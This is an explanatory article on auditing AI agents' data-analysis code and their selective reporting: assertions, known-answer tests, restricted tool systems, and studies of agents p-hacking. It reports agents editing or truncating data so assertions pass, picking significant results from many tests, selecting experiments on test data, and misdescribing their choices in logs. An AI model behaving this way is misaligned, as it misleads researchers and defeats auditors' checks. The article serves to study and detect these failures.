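The checks did not make the analyses more expensive. RADAR ran all 104 KramaBench tasks for $1.16 in model fees and averaged 89 seconds per task, compared with $3.47 and 307 seconds for DS-STAR. It did slightly worse on the easy questions in DABStep, with 80.6% correct instead of 86.1%, a difference of only four questions out of 72. The main drawback is that someone has to write the rules, and each rule covers only certain kinds of query.

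None of the rules in the paper would clearly have caught the errors in the sleep study. The filter `age > 18` is valid. The faulty join specified a matching column, the participant's number, but went wrong because some numbers appeared several times. Catching these errors requires checks written for the particular analysis.

### Assertions about rows

Researchers can add such checks to an ordinary script. An *assertion* is a line that states a condition, and the script stops with an error if the condition is false. Two assertions cover both errors in the sleep study:

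```python
adults = people[people["age"] >= 18]
left_out = people[~people["id"].isin(adults["id"])]
assert (left_out["age"] < 18).all()

data = adults.merge(shifts, on="id", how="left")
assert len(data) == len(adults)
```

The first assertion checks that everyone the filter removed is under 18. With the wrong filter, the removed group would include participant 3, who is exactly 18, and the script would stop. It would also stop if someone's age were missing, which is useful if the plan doesn't specify how to handle missing ages. The second assertion checks that the join leaves the number of rows unchanged. The join turns 8 rows into 13, so the script stops before it reports that shift workers sleep longer.

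Neither assertion requires anyone to know the correct number of adults, so the same approach works for datasets of any size.

Assertions take little effort to write, but someone other than the agent writing the script should write them from the plan, preferably before the agent starts. An agent that misreads the plan as "over 18" will write `> 18` in the filter and `<= 18` in the assertion, so the assertion will pass despite the error.

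An assertion turns a silent error into a crash. Agents are good at getting rid of crashes, but they don't always fix the cause. For example, an agent could make the second assertion pass by adding `data = data.head(len(adults))`, which keeps only the first eight rows. Participant 7 would then appear four times, and participants 8, 9 and 10 would be missing. Bridgeford and colleagues warn that agents sometimes alter the tests instead, so it makes sense to keep assertions in a file that the agent can't edit. When an assertion fails and the agent then gets it to pass, someone should read the change.

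### Data with a known answer

Another way to test a script is to run it on made-up data for which the correct result is known. Suppose the agent has put the comparison of shift workers with other adults into a function called `compare_groups`. This test uses four invented people:

```python
people = pd.DataFrame({"id": [1, 2, 3, 4],
                       "age": [30, 30, 30, 18],
                       "hours": [8, 8, 7, 5]})
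shifts = pd.DataFrame({"id": [3, 4, 4, 4],
                       "shift_date": ["Mon", "Mon", "Tue", "Wed"]})
assert round(compare_groups(people, shifts), 2) == -2.0
```

The two people without night shifts each sleep 8 hours. The other two sleep 7 and 5 hours, so their mean is 6 and the correct difference is −2.0. The faulty join counts person 4 three times and returns −2.5. The wrong filter drops person 4, who is exactly 18, and returns −1.0. The test fails in both cases, so the auditor can detect either error without reading the function.

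The numbers have to be chosen so that a mistake in the script changes the result. If both shift workers slept 6 hours, counting one of them three times would not change the mean, and the faulty join would pass. If everyone were 30, the wrong filter would pass too. Whoever designs the data has to anticipate how the script could go wrong, for example on repeated rows, boundary values or missing entries.

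Four rows are enough for a comparison of means, but some statistical methods need far more. One project Li and colleagues describe is a rewrite of bayesm, an R package for Bayesian models. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for an unknown quantity, such as how strongly price affects purchases, and uses data to narrow it. The software returns thousands of random draws from the narrowed range. A single result can look reasonable even when the draws are slightly wrong.

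The developers used *simulation-based calibration*, in which a program picks a true value at random from the starting range, simulates data with it and has the software analyse the data. The program then counts how many of the software's draws fall below the true value. With 99 independent draws, the count can be anything from 0 to 99, and if the software is correct, each count is equally likely. One dataset therefore can't show whether the software is correct, but over thousands of repetitions, correct software gives a flat histogram of counts. If low counts are too common, the draws tend to be too high.

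The agent had added new methods to the package, and their first versions produced plausible results. In one, according to The Decoder, the agent had inverted a setting, so the program used 1 divided by the intended value. There was also an error in the calculation itself, which earlier tests comparing results with existing software had missed. It showed only in the calibration with thousands of simulated datasets, where the histogram sloped before the correction and was roughly flat afterwards.

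Simulated data can contain only the problems its author thought of. Li and colleagues found that real data repeatedly exposed cases that small synthetic datasets had missed. In the turtle study, a simulated season would reveal the wrong mean only if the simulation left out the nights without nests, as the field team's records did. Someone who knew about this omission would probably have put it in the plan already. A simulation also can't reveal that participants wrote down their hours in bed.

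### Assembling an analysis from validated tools

Restricted tools reduce the amount of new code that has to be checked for mistakes. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026) built ESFlow, a system for analysing climate simulations. Experts wrote and validated 24 tools for river and land data, with about 5,000 lines of Python in total. Some tools load data or extract a variable, and others calculate statistics or draw maps.

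The language model doesn't write any Python. It reads a catalogue of the tools and writes a list of steps, and a program checks that the tools exist and that the steps fit together before running them. In simplified form, a step looks like this:

```yaml
tool: extract_gridded_field
variable: QVEGE+QVEGT+QSOIL
years: [1985, 1986, 1987, 1988, 1989]
```

This extracts the total evaporation from land and plants over five years. The tools convert the units and weight map cells by area, so the model can't get those steps wrong.

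Zhou, Qian and Leung tested the system with six models on seven tasks. The tasks ranged from a three-step summary of river measurements to a 23-step comparison of whole river basins with observations. Each model attempted each task four times with the tools and four times by writing its own Python script. If a run crashed, the model received the error message and had up to three chances to fix it.

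| | Tools, first attempt | Tools, after repairs | Own code, first attempt | Own code, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 137 | 143 | 9 | 15 |
| Silent error | 8 | 8 | 27 | 66 |
| Visibly wrong | 0 | 3 | 21 | 37 |
| Crash or missing output | 23 | 14 | 111 | 50 |
| Total runs | 168 | 168 | 168 | 168 |

After repairs, 5% of the finished analyses built from tools contained a silent error, compared with 56% of those in the models' own code. Of the 61 crashed scripts of their own that the models got running, only 6 were then correct, and 39 contained a silent error. Of the 9 repaired runs that used the tools, 6 were correct and none contained a silent error.

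Different models often made the same mistake when writing code. One task asked for extremes of river flow, and five of the six models first averaged the daily measurements by month, which smooths out the extremes. A reviewing model from another company would probably have missed this mistake.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to free code. A result counted as correct only if its numbers exactly matched those of a reference that used the same tools. In one run, GPT-5's script didn't account for coastal map cells being partly ocean, and its averages for river basins were within 1–2% of the reference. That was a real mistake, but a script that differed because of a reasonable choice would also have failed. The models also had to write each script in one go, without opening the data files. An agent that could look at the data first would presumably have crashed less often. The study is therefore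 better evidence that the tools work than that free code fails 95% of the time.

De Filippis and colleagues take a similar approach in REDAC, their chatbot for gene activity data. The language model fills in a form with the settings for R functions that the developers wrote in advance. In 150 tests of each mode, 75.3% succeeded with the form and 11.0% when the model wrote its own code. The code ran but gave an analytically wrong result in 30.0% of the tests where the model wrote it, and in none of the tests with the form. The faulty `~0` can't occur with the form, because the model never writes that line.

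Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, wrote the unrestricted code, and newer models would probably do better. Even Llama got the analysis right when the request named DESeq, an R package with its own function for the statistics. Asking an agent to use an established package may provide part of the benefit without a special system.

### Wrong settings and wrong tools

Validated tools don't guarantee a correct analysis, because the model can still call the wrong tool or choose the wrong settings. All eight silent errors with ESFlow occurred because one small model, o4-mini, chose the wrong settings. It repeatedly turned "1985–1989" into `[1985, 1989]`, so the tools analysed two years instead of five. The program accepted this because a list of two years is valid input.

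Even an auditor who doesn't know Python can find that mistake in seconds by comparing the list of steps, typically about 15 lines, with the plan. Restricted tools make the remaining errors easier to see, as long as the settings have clear names.

The catalogue can also cause errors. It once listed several evaporation datasets without naming their variables, and every model that Zhou and colleagues tested guessed the wrong variable name. Listing one dataset with its variable name solved the problem. A vague catalogue entry, like a vague analysis plan, leaves the model to guess, but it affects everyone who uses the tool.

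The most common failure in REDAC was misinterpreting words such as "up" and "down", which specify whether the user wants genes with higher or lower activity. This happened in 23.3% of the restricted tests. De Filippis and colleagues dealt with it by running the analysis anyway and returning the genes that differ between the groups. This is friendlier than an error message, but someone who asked only for genes with higher activity could receive a list that includes genes with lower activity. An error message would be safer unless the chatbot clearly tells the user about the change.

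An outdated tool is harder to notice. If a new version of the climate simulation changes the meaning of a variable, the old tool may keep running and return wrong numbers. Every analysis that uses the tool will contain the same error, so comparing the analyses won't reveal it. Zhou and colleagues recommend tying each version of the tools to a version of the simulation and regularly testing the tools against known results.

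### What the restriction costs

ESFlow's tools cover rivers and land, but not the atmosphere, the oceans or sea ice. Its lists of steps can't include conditions such as "use the second dataset if the first has gaps". When asked for something the tools didn't cover, some models still put together an analysis from the tools they had. The result would come from validated code but answer a different question from the one asked.

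Research is especially likely to run into this limit because a new question often needs a step that nobody has programmed. An agent can write the missing step as a new tool, which the laboratory then audits and adds to the catalogue. Zhou, Qian and Leung argue that a short function with clearly defined inputs and outputs is much easier to test than a whole script, and that a few known-answer tests are often enough.

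Whether restricted tools save reading time depends on how often the laboratory repeats similar analyses. At the illustrative speed of 200 lines an hour, reading ESFlow's 5,000 lines would take 25 hours, and reading a typical 15-line list of steps would take under 5 minutes. A script that a model writes from scratch for one of these tasks might have 200 lines and take an hour to read. The tools would then save time after about 27 analyses. A group that produces the same diagnostics for every new climate simulation will reach that number quickly. A doctoral student with one unusual dataset probably won't, and is better off with a script written from scratch, a few assertions and a small dataset with a known answer.

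## Discarded analyses that a correct script does not show

An error-free script can still support a false finding, because it contains only the analysis the agent kept. Suppose the sleep researchers recruit 500 adults and record twenty other things about each, such as coffee intake, screen time and commute length. They ask an agent what affects sleep. The agent tests all twenty, finds a p-value below 0.05 only for commute length, and writes a tidy script with just that regression.

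Suppose an AI runs twenty tests and its final script contains only one, with a correct filter, join and formula. Anyone who re-runs the script gets the same estimate, and so does someone who re-implements the final analysis from a description. The script returns exactly what it should, so this isn't a silent error. But the reader doesn't know about the other nineteen tests, which affect how much evidence the one result provides.

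### The best of twenty tests

*Analytic flexibility* is the freedom to analyse the same data in several defensible ways. *Selective reporting* means choosing which analysis to report based on its result, and is usually called p-hacking when the aim is a significant p-value. *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020) lists typical practices, including dropping inconvenient observations or outcomes and choosing convenient covariates. A researcher could defend many of these choices individually, so an auditor who compares the script with the paper's methods section may find nothing wrong.

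If there is no real effect, a valid test still gives a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of datasets. The chance that at least one of $k$ independent tests does so is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

For twenty tests, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.358$, or about 64%, so the sleep agent would probably have had something to report even if none of the twenty things affected sleep. The chance is 23% for five tests and 99.4% for a hundred.

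Tests on the same data are rarely independent. Twenty versions of one regression with slightly different covariates will mostly give similar results, so the chance of at least one false positive is well below the 64% expected from twenty independent tests, although still above 5%. The chance is much closer to 64% when the twenty tests use unrelated variables.

A reader who knows that there were twenty tests can correct for them, but the script doesn't show that number. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests and accept only p-values below 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false positive back to just under 5%.

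In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude Code a behavioural dataset on 100 people and asking whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities (*p* = 0.019). It also mentioned the other comparisons. Ten variables would give 45 pairs, and 45 independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 58% of the time even if there were no real patterns.

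Counting tests doesn't always solve the problem, because an agent can use the data to choose an analysis and then run only that one. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives the example of a minimum wage study that could look at teenagers or adults. If the agent picks teenagers because their employment seems to have changed more, the p-value is invalid even if the agent never tests the adults. This is because the agent would have picked adults if the data had come out differently.

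### Why extra attempts help with software

Agents can try variants of an analysis much faster than people can. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each agent fit 100 models to a dataset, which took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. When there is no effect, the first significant result takes an average of twenty independent tests. At the same rates, twenty tests would take about three minutes and cost about 34 cents.

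An agent asked to find a significant effect may treat a p-value of 0.3 like an error message and revise the analysis until it gets a significant result.

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that this is why agents' success at writing software doesn't carry over to empirical science. In software, each new version has to pass tests and meet a specification, so every round narrows the set of acceptable programs. A scientific claim has to match nature, and new evidence from experiments and replications rules out wrong claims. An agent that reanalyzes the same dataset gets no new evidence. Each round gives it another way to describe the data, so the set of plausible claims grows. They conclude that an agent's findings are hypotheses until experiments confirm them.

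The contrast is a little too sharp, because an auditor can test analysis code against a plan, as a programmer tests software against a specification. Existing data can also refute a claim if someone stated the claim before looking at the data. But the main point holds, because no test suite can show whether commuting affects sleep, and a low p-value is a poor substitute if the agent searched for an analysis that produced it.

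Fa and Culjak illustrate the problem using US health survey data on vitamin D and depression. An agent that had to support a link found that depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (*p* = 0.0006). Another agent that had to support the absence of a link found practically no difference (*p* = 0.855).

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Converted to the same units, the second agent's 95% interval runs from −0.050 to 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate, so the two results are compatible even though only the first is statistically significant. The prompts also specified many of the choices. The first agent's prompt required it to use the survey's weights and adjust for a long list of characteristics, while the second's required it to ignore the weights and adjust for little more than age and sex. The test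 shows how easily a user can obtain either conclusion, but not that agents would arrive at these analyses on their own.

### Agents under pressure to find something

Gunsilius and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, because they knew the right answer. They simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The data included nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The agents could choose which outcome, participants and covariates to use, and the researchers asked them for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study.

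GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97 of the 99 datasets (98%) where its code ran. The rate was 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5. Eighteen independent tests would give at least one significant result only about 60% of the time, so Luna almost certainly ran tests beyond those on the eighteen measurements, for instance on subgroups.

Luna's scripts were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran them on new datasets with no effect, the scripts gave false positives only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as a valid test at the 5% level should. The false findings came from choosing which script to keep, so an auditor could have read every line and correctly approved every script.

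A model might behave unusually on simulated data, so the experiment also used data from three published economics studies, with a shuffled or invented treatment that couldn't have had an effect. Luna still reported significant results in 97% of 102 datasets.

The request matters a great deal, though. These prompts encouraged the agent to explore and asked it to discuss how exploratory the finding was. An agent with one specific claim to test has fewer choices to make. When Holtdirk and colleagues had a model reanalyse published claims, switching from a supportive to a critical prompt changed the share of effect sizes it recovered by only 4 percentage points.

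Pressure can also change the conclusion with little effect on the estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data from a project in which 73 human teams had tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 10% of runs with a neutral prompt and in 90% of runs when told to look for supporting results, though the estimates barely changed. The agent mostly left out the rule it used to draw a conclusion from the estimates, such as requiring four of six to be negative and significant. An auditor who checked only the regressions would have found little difference between the two sets of runs.

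Newer models seem less responsive to a user's opinions. Miao and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 either a pro- or an anti-immigration persona, and the agents' findings tended to match the persona. Gunsilius and colleagues found a similar effect with Sonnet 4.6 but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. This is only partly reassuring, because Luna also found a significant effect in 97 of 99 datasets that had none. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) suggests that capable models may be easier to sway, because they identify more alternative analyses and detect more cues about what the user wants.

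### Human analysts select too

People searched for significant results long before agents existed, so it isn't obvious that agents need stricter checks. The immigration project allows a direct comparison. Its 73 teams had the same data and question, but their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

Alizadeh and colleagues compared twenty of those teams with twenty runs each of Claude Code and Codex. The human teams fitted 16 models on average, Codex 18 and Claude Code 53. Codex roughly kept to its plan, while the human teams ran about 1.8 times as many models as their plans implied and Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many.

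Miao and colleagues measured how unusual the human results were. They collected thousands of analyses of the immigration question by agents and kept the 4,392 that passed an AI review. For each human result, they calculated an *m-value*, roughly the share of the agents' analyses that were at least as extreme. Of the statistically significant human results, 40% were in the most extreme 5%, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results.

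Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people report results very selectively. But the human analyses were judged against the agents' analyses, so a human team with a good idea that no agent thought of would also look extreme. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that none of the agents used. The figures support the objection that people also select which results to report, but they don't establish that people do it more than agents.

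The objection is therefore right about the behaviour, but it matters more when it takes little time and effort. A human team needs days or weeks to produce a second analysis that points the other way. Agents are also no longer rare in research. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 20% of 1,260 surveyed social scientists had adopted them.

Ordinary peer review is unlikely to catch the problem. Miao and colleagues showed summaries of 40 of the agents' analyses to reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field. In 31 cases, at least two of the three reviewers found no major error, and those 31 included analyses from both sides of each debate. Even careful reviewers could miss the problem, because a summary of one analysis contains no information about the other 99.

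### What the execution log adds

People rarely record the analyses they discard, but an agent's execution log can contain every analysis the agent discarded. Miao and colleagues argue that agents make selective analysis easier to carry out but also, because of these logs, easier to detect.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much the log helps with Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write the paper. Both run several experiments and use an internal scoring step to choose the best one. That choice should depend on the training and validation data, with the test data reserved for a final check, so that the reported results are not inflated.

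Luo and colleagues gave the scoring steps of Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. Then they reversed only the test results, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. If the systems had ignored the test data, their choices would have stayed the same. Instead, the share of trials in which Agent Laboratory chose the originally top-ranked experiment fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. For The AI Scientist v2, it fell from 82.0% to 31.5%, and the system chose the originally bottom-ranked experiment, which now had the best test result, 49% of the time.

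They then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check for this and three other problems. For each problem, it checked 200 projects, half of which had the problem. In one condition they gave it only the finished paper, and in the other they also gave it the logs and code.

| Problem | Found from paper alone | False alarms | Found with logs and code | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
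| Reporting the best test result | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Leakage of test data into training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of performance measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |

Overall accuracy rose from 51.4%, about chance, to 74.0%. The experiment added logs and code together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The log probably mattered more for selective reporting, because it contains the discarded experiments. Luo and colleagues created some of the leakage and misuse examples by hand, and real cases may be harder to spot.

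The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If one project in ten reported only its best test result, then out of every 100 projects the reviewer would correctly flag about 7 and wrongly flag 24. Only 22% of its flags would be correct, so a person would have to check each one in the log.

An auditor with the full log can still miss selective reporting if it checks only for other faults. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with prompts that ranged from sceptical to openly encouraging p-hacking. Depending on the dataset, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the two extremes. An AI auditor read every transcript and rejected 23% of the runs with a neutral prompt and 57% of those with the most aggressive one. Even among the runs it accepted, the prompt still shifted the conclusions.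 The auditor was looking for faults such as invented results and missing measures of uncertainty, and an analysis with none of those faults can still have been picked from fifty attempts because of its result.

The agent's commentary in the log isn't reliable either. Gunsilius and colleagues had Luna prepare a finding on immigration for a think tank. It ran the same regression on six outcomes and described the extra ones as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but then chose the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate". An auditor should therefore count the statistical models in the commands and outputs, and give little weight to the agent's reasons for running them.

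Even a complete log covers only one session. A researcher can run ten sessions and submit the log of the one with the result they prefer, or read the first result and reword the request. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the prompts along with the code and data, but this helps only if the researcher publishes all the prompts.

### Replaying the agent

A log also can't show what the agent would have done with different data, as in the choice between teenagers and adults. Gunsilius and colleagues estimate this by rerunning the agent with the same prompt on many random parts of the data and recording how often it chooses the same analysis. This works because an agent, unlike a person, can start again without remembering the first attempt.

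Some of these parts are favourable, meaning that the original analysis gives a p-value at least as low as it did on the full data. Let $a_1$ be the share of favourable parts on which the agent chooses that analysis again, and $a_0$ the share of the other parts on which it does. The corrected p-value is

$$p^{*} = \frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0}$$

If there is no effect, a share $p$ of datasets will be favourable by chance. The formula gives the share of favourable datasets among those where the agent would have reported this analysis. If the result doesn't affect whether the agent reports the analysis, $a_1$ equals $a_0$ and the p-value stays the same.

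In the think-tank example, the original p-value was 0.0123. Luna chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable parts (15.8%) and 32 of 500 others (6.4%), so

$$p^{*} = \frac{0.0123 \times 0.158}{0.0123 \times 0.158 + 0.9877 \times 0.064} \approx 0.030$$

The evidence is weaker than Luna reported but still significant. In the simulated trials, with 640 replays per dataset, the correction reduced Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%.

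The 1,000 replays needed for this one p-value would cost about $1,700 at the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid. They also require the same model and settings, which may no longer be available a year later, and a prompt that nobody changed after seeing results.

The correction also misses real effects. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the increase in 79% of datasets, while the replay method, with 240 replays, detected an effect in only 50%.

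### What to ask for and what it costs to check

For a researcher who already has a specific question, the easiest protection is an analysis plan fixed in advance. Comparing a one-page plan with the final script takes minutes. The auditor also has to confirm that the plan was written before the agent first saw the outcomes, because an agent that writes the plan after exploring the data has already selected its analysis. The plan should name one main analysis and state which results would count as support. Otherwise, an agent can run all the planned regressions and still choose its conclusion afterwards, as Claude Code did in the immigration study.

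A plan limits what an agent can discover, which is a drawback if the researchers don't yet know what to look for. They can instead let the agent explore one half of the data, keep the other half hidden from it, and then run the analysis it chooses once on the hidden half. However, a test that would detect a real effect 80% of the time with all the data detects it only about 50% of the time with half the data.

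The execution log takes longer to check than a plan. Claude Code averaged 53 models per run, so an auditor who spent a minute on each would need just under an hour. A program can extract the list of models from the log. The log is essential when there was no plan, and only the log shows whether the agent followed a plan on its first attempt or returned to it after trying other things. In the eye study, for example, one agent reran a crashed script and reported only the second run.

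Finally, the researchers can report the results of all reasonable variants, which gives readers far more information than any single p-value. Miao and colleagues did this for the immigration question for about $100. Of the 4,392 analyses they kept, 71% gave a negative estimate, and the sign depended most on whether the analysis measured the number of immigrants already in a country or the number arriving.

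Deciding which variants are reasonable takes the most time. Reading 4,392 specifications at a minute each would take 73 hours, and the AI reviewer that read them agreed with the majority of human reviewers on only 70% of a sample. Judging the options for each choice separately is quicker. An analysis with seven choices and three options for each has $3^7 = 2{,}187$ variants but only 21 options to judge, although a few combinations may need a closer look.

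Choosing which variants to run takes domain knowledge, and someone who has it should approve the options before seeing the results. Otherwise the list of variants can itself be selective. A researcher could hide an effect by adding hundreds of variants with a poor measure of the outcome, or find one by leaving out the variants that remove it. The result that most variants agree on can also be wrong. If most of them omit an important covariate, the few that include it may be the only ones worth reading.
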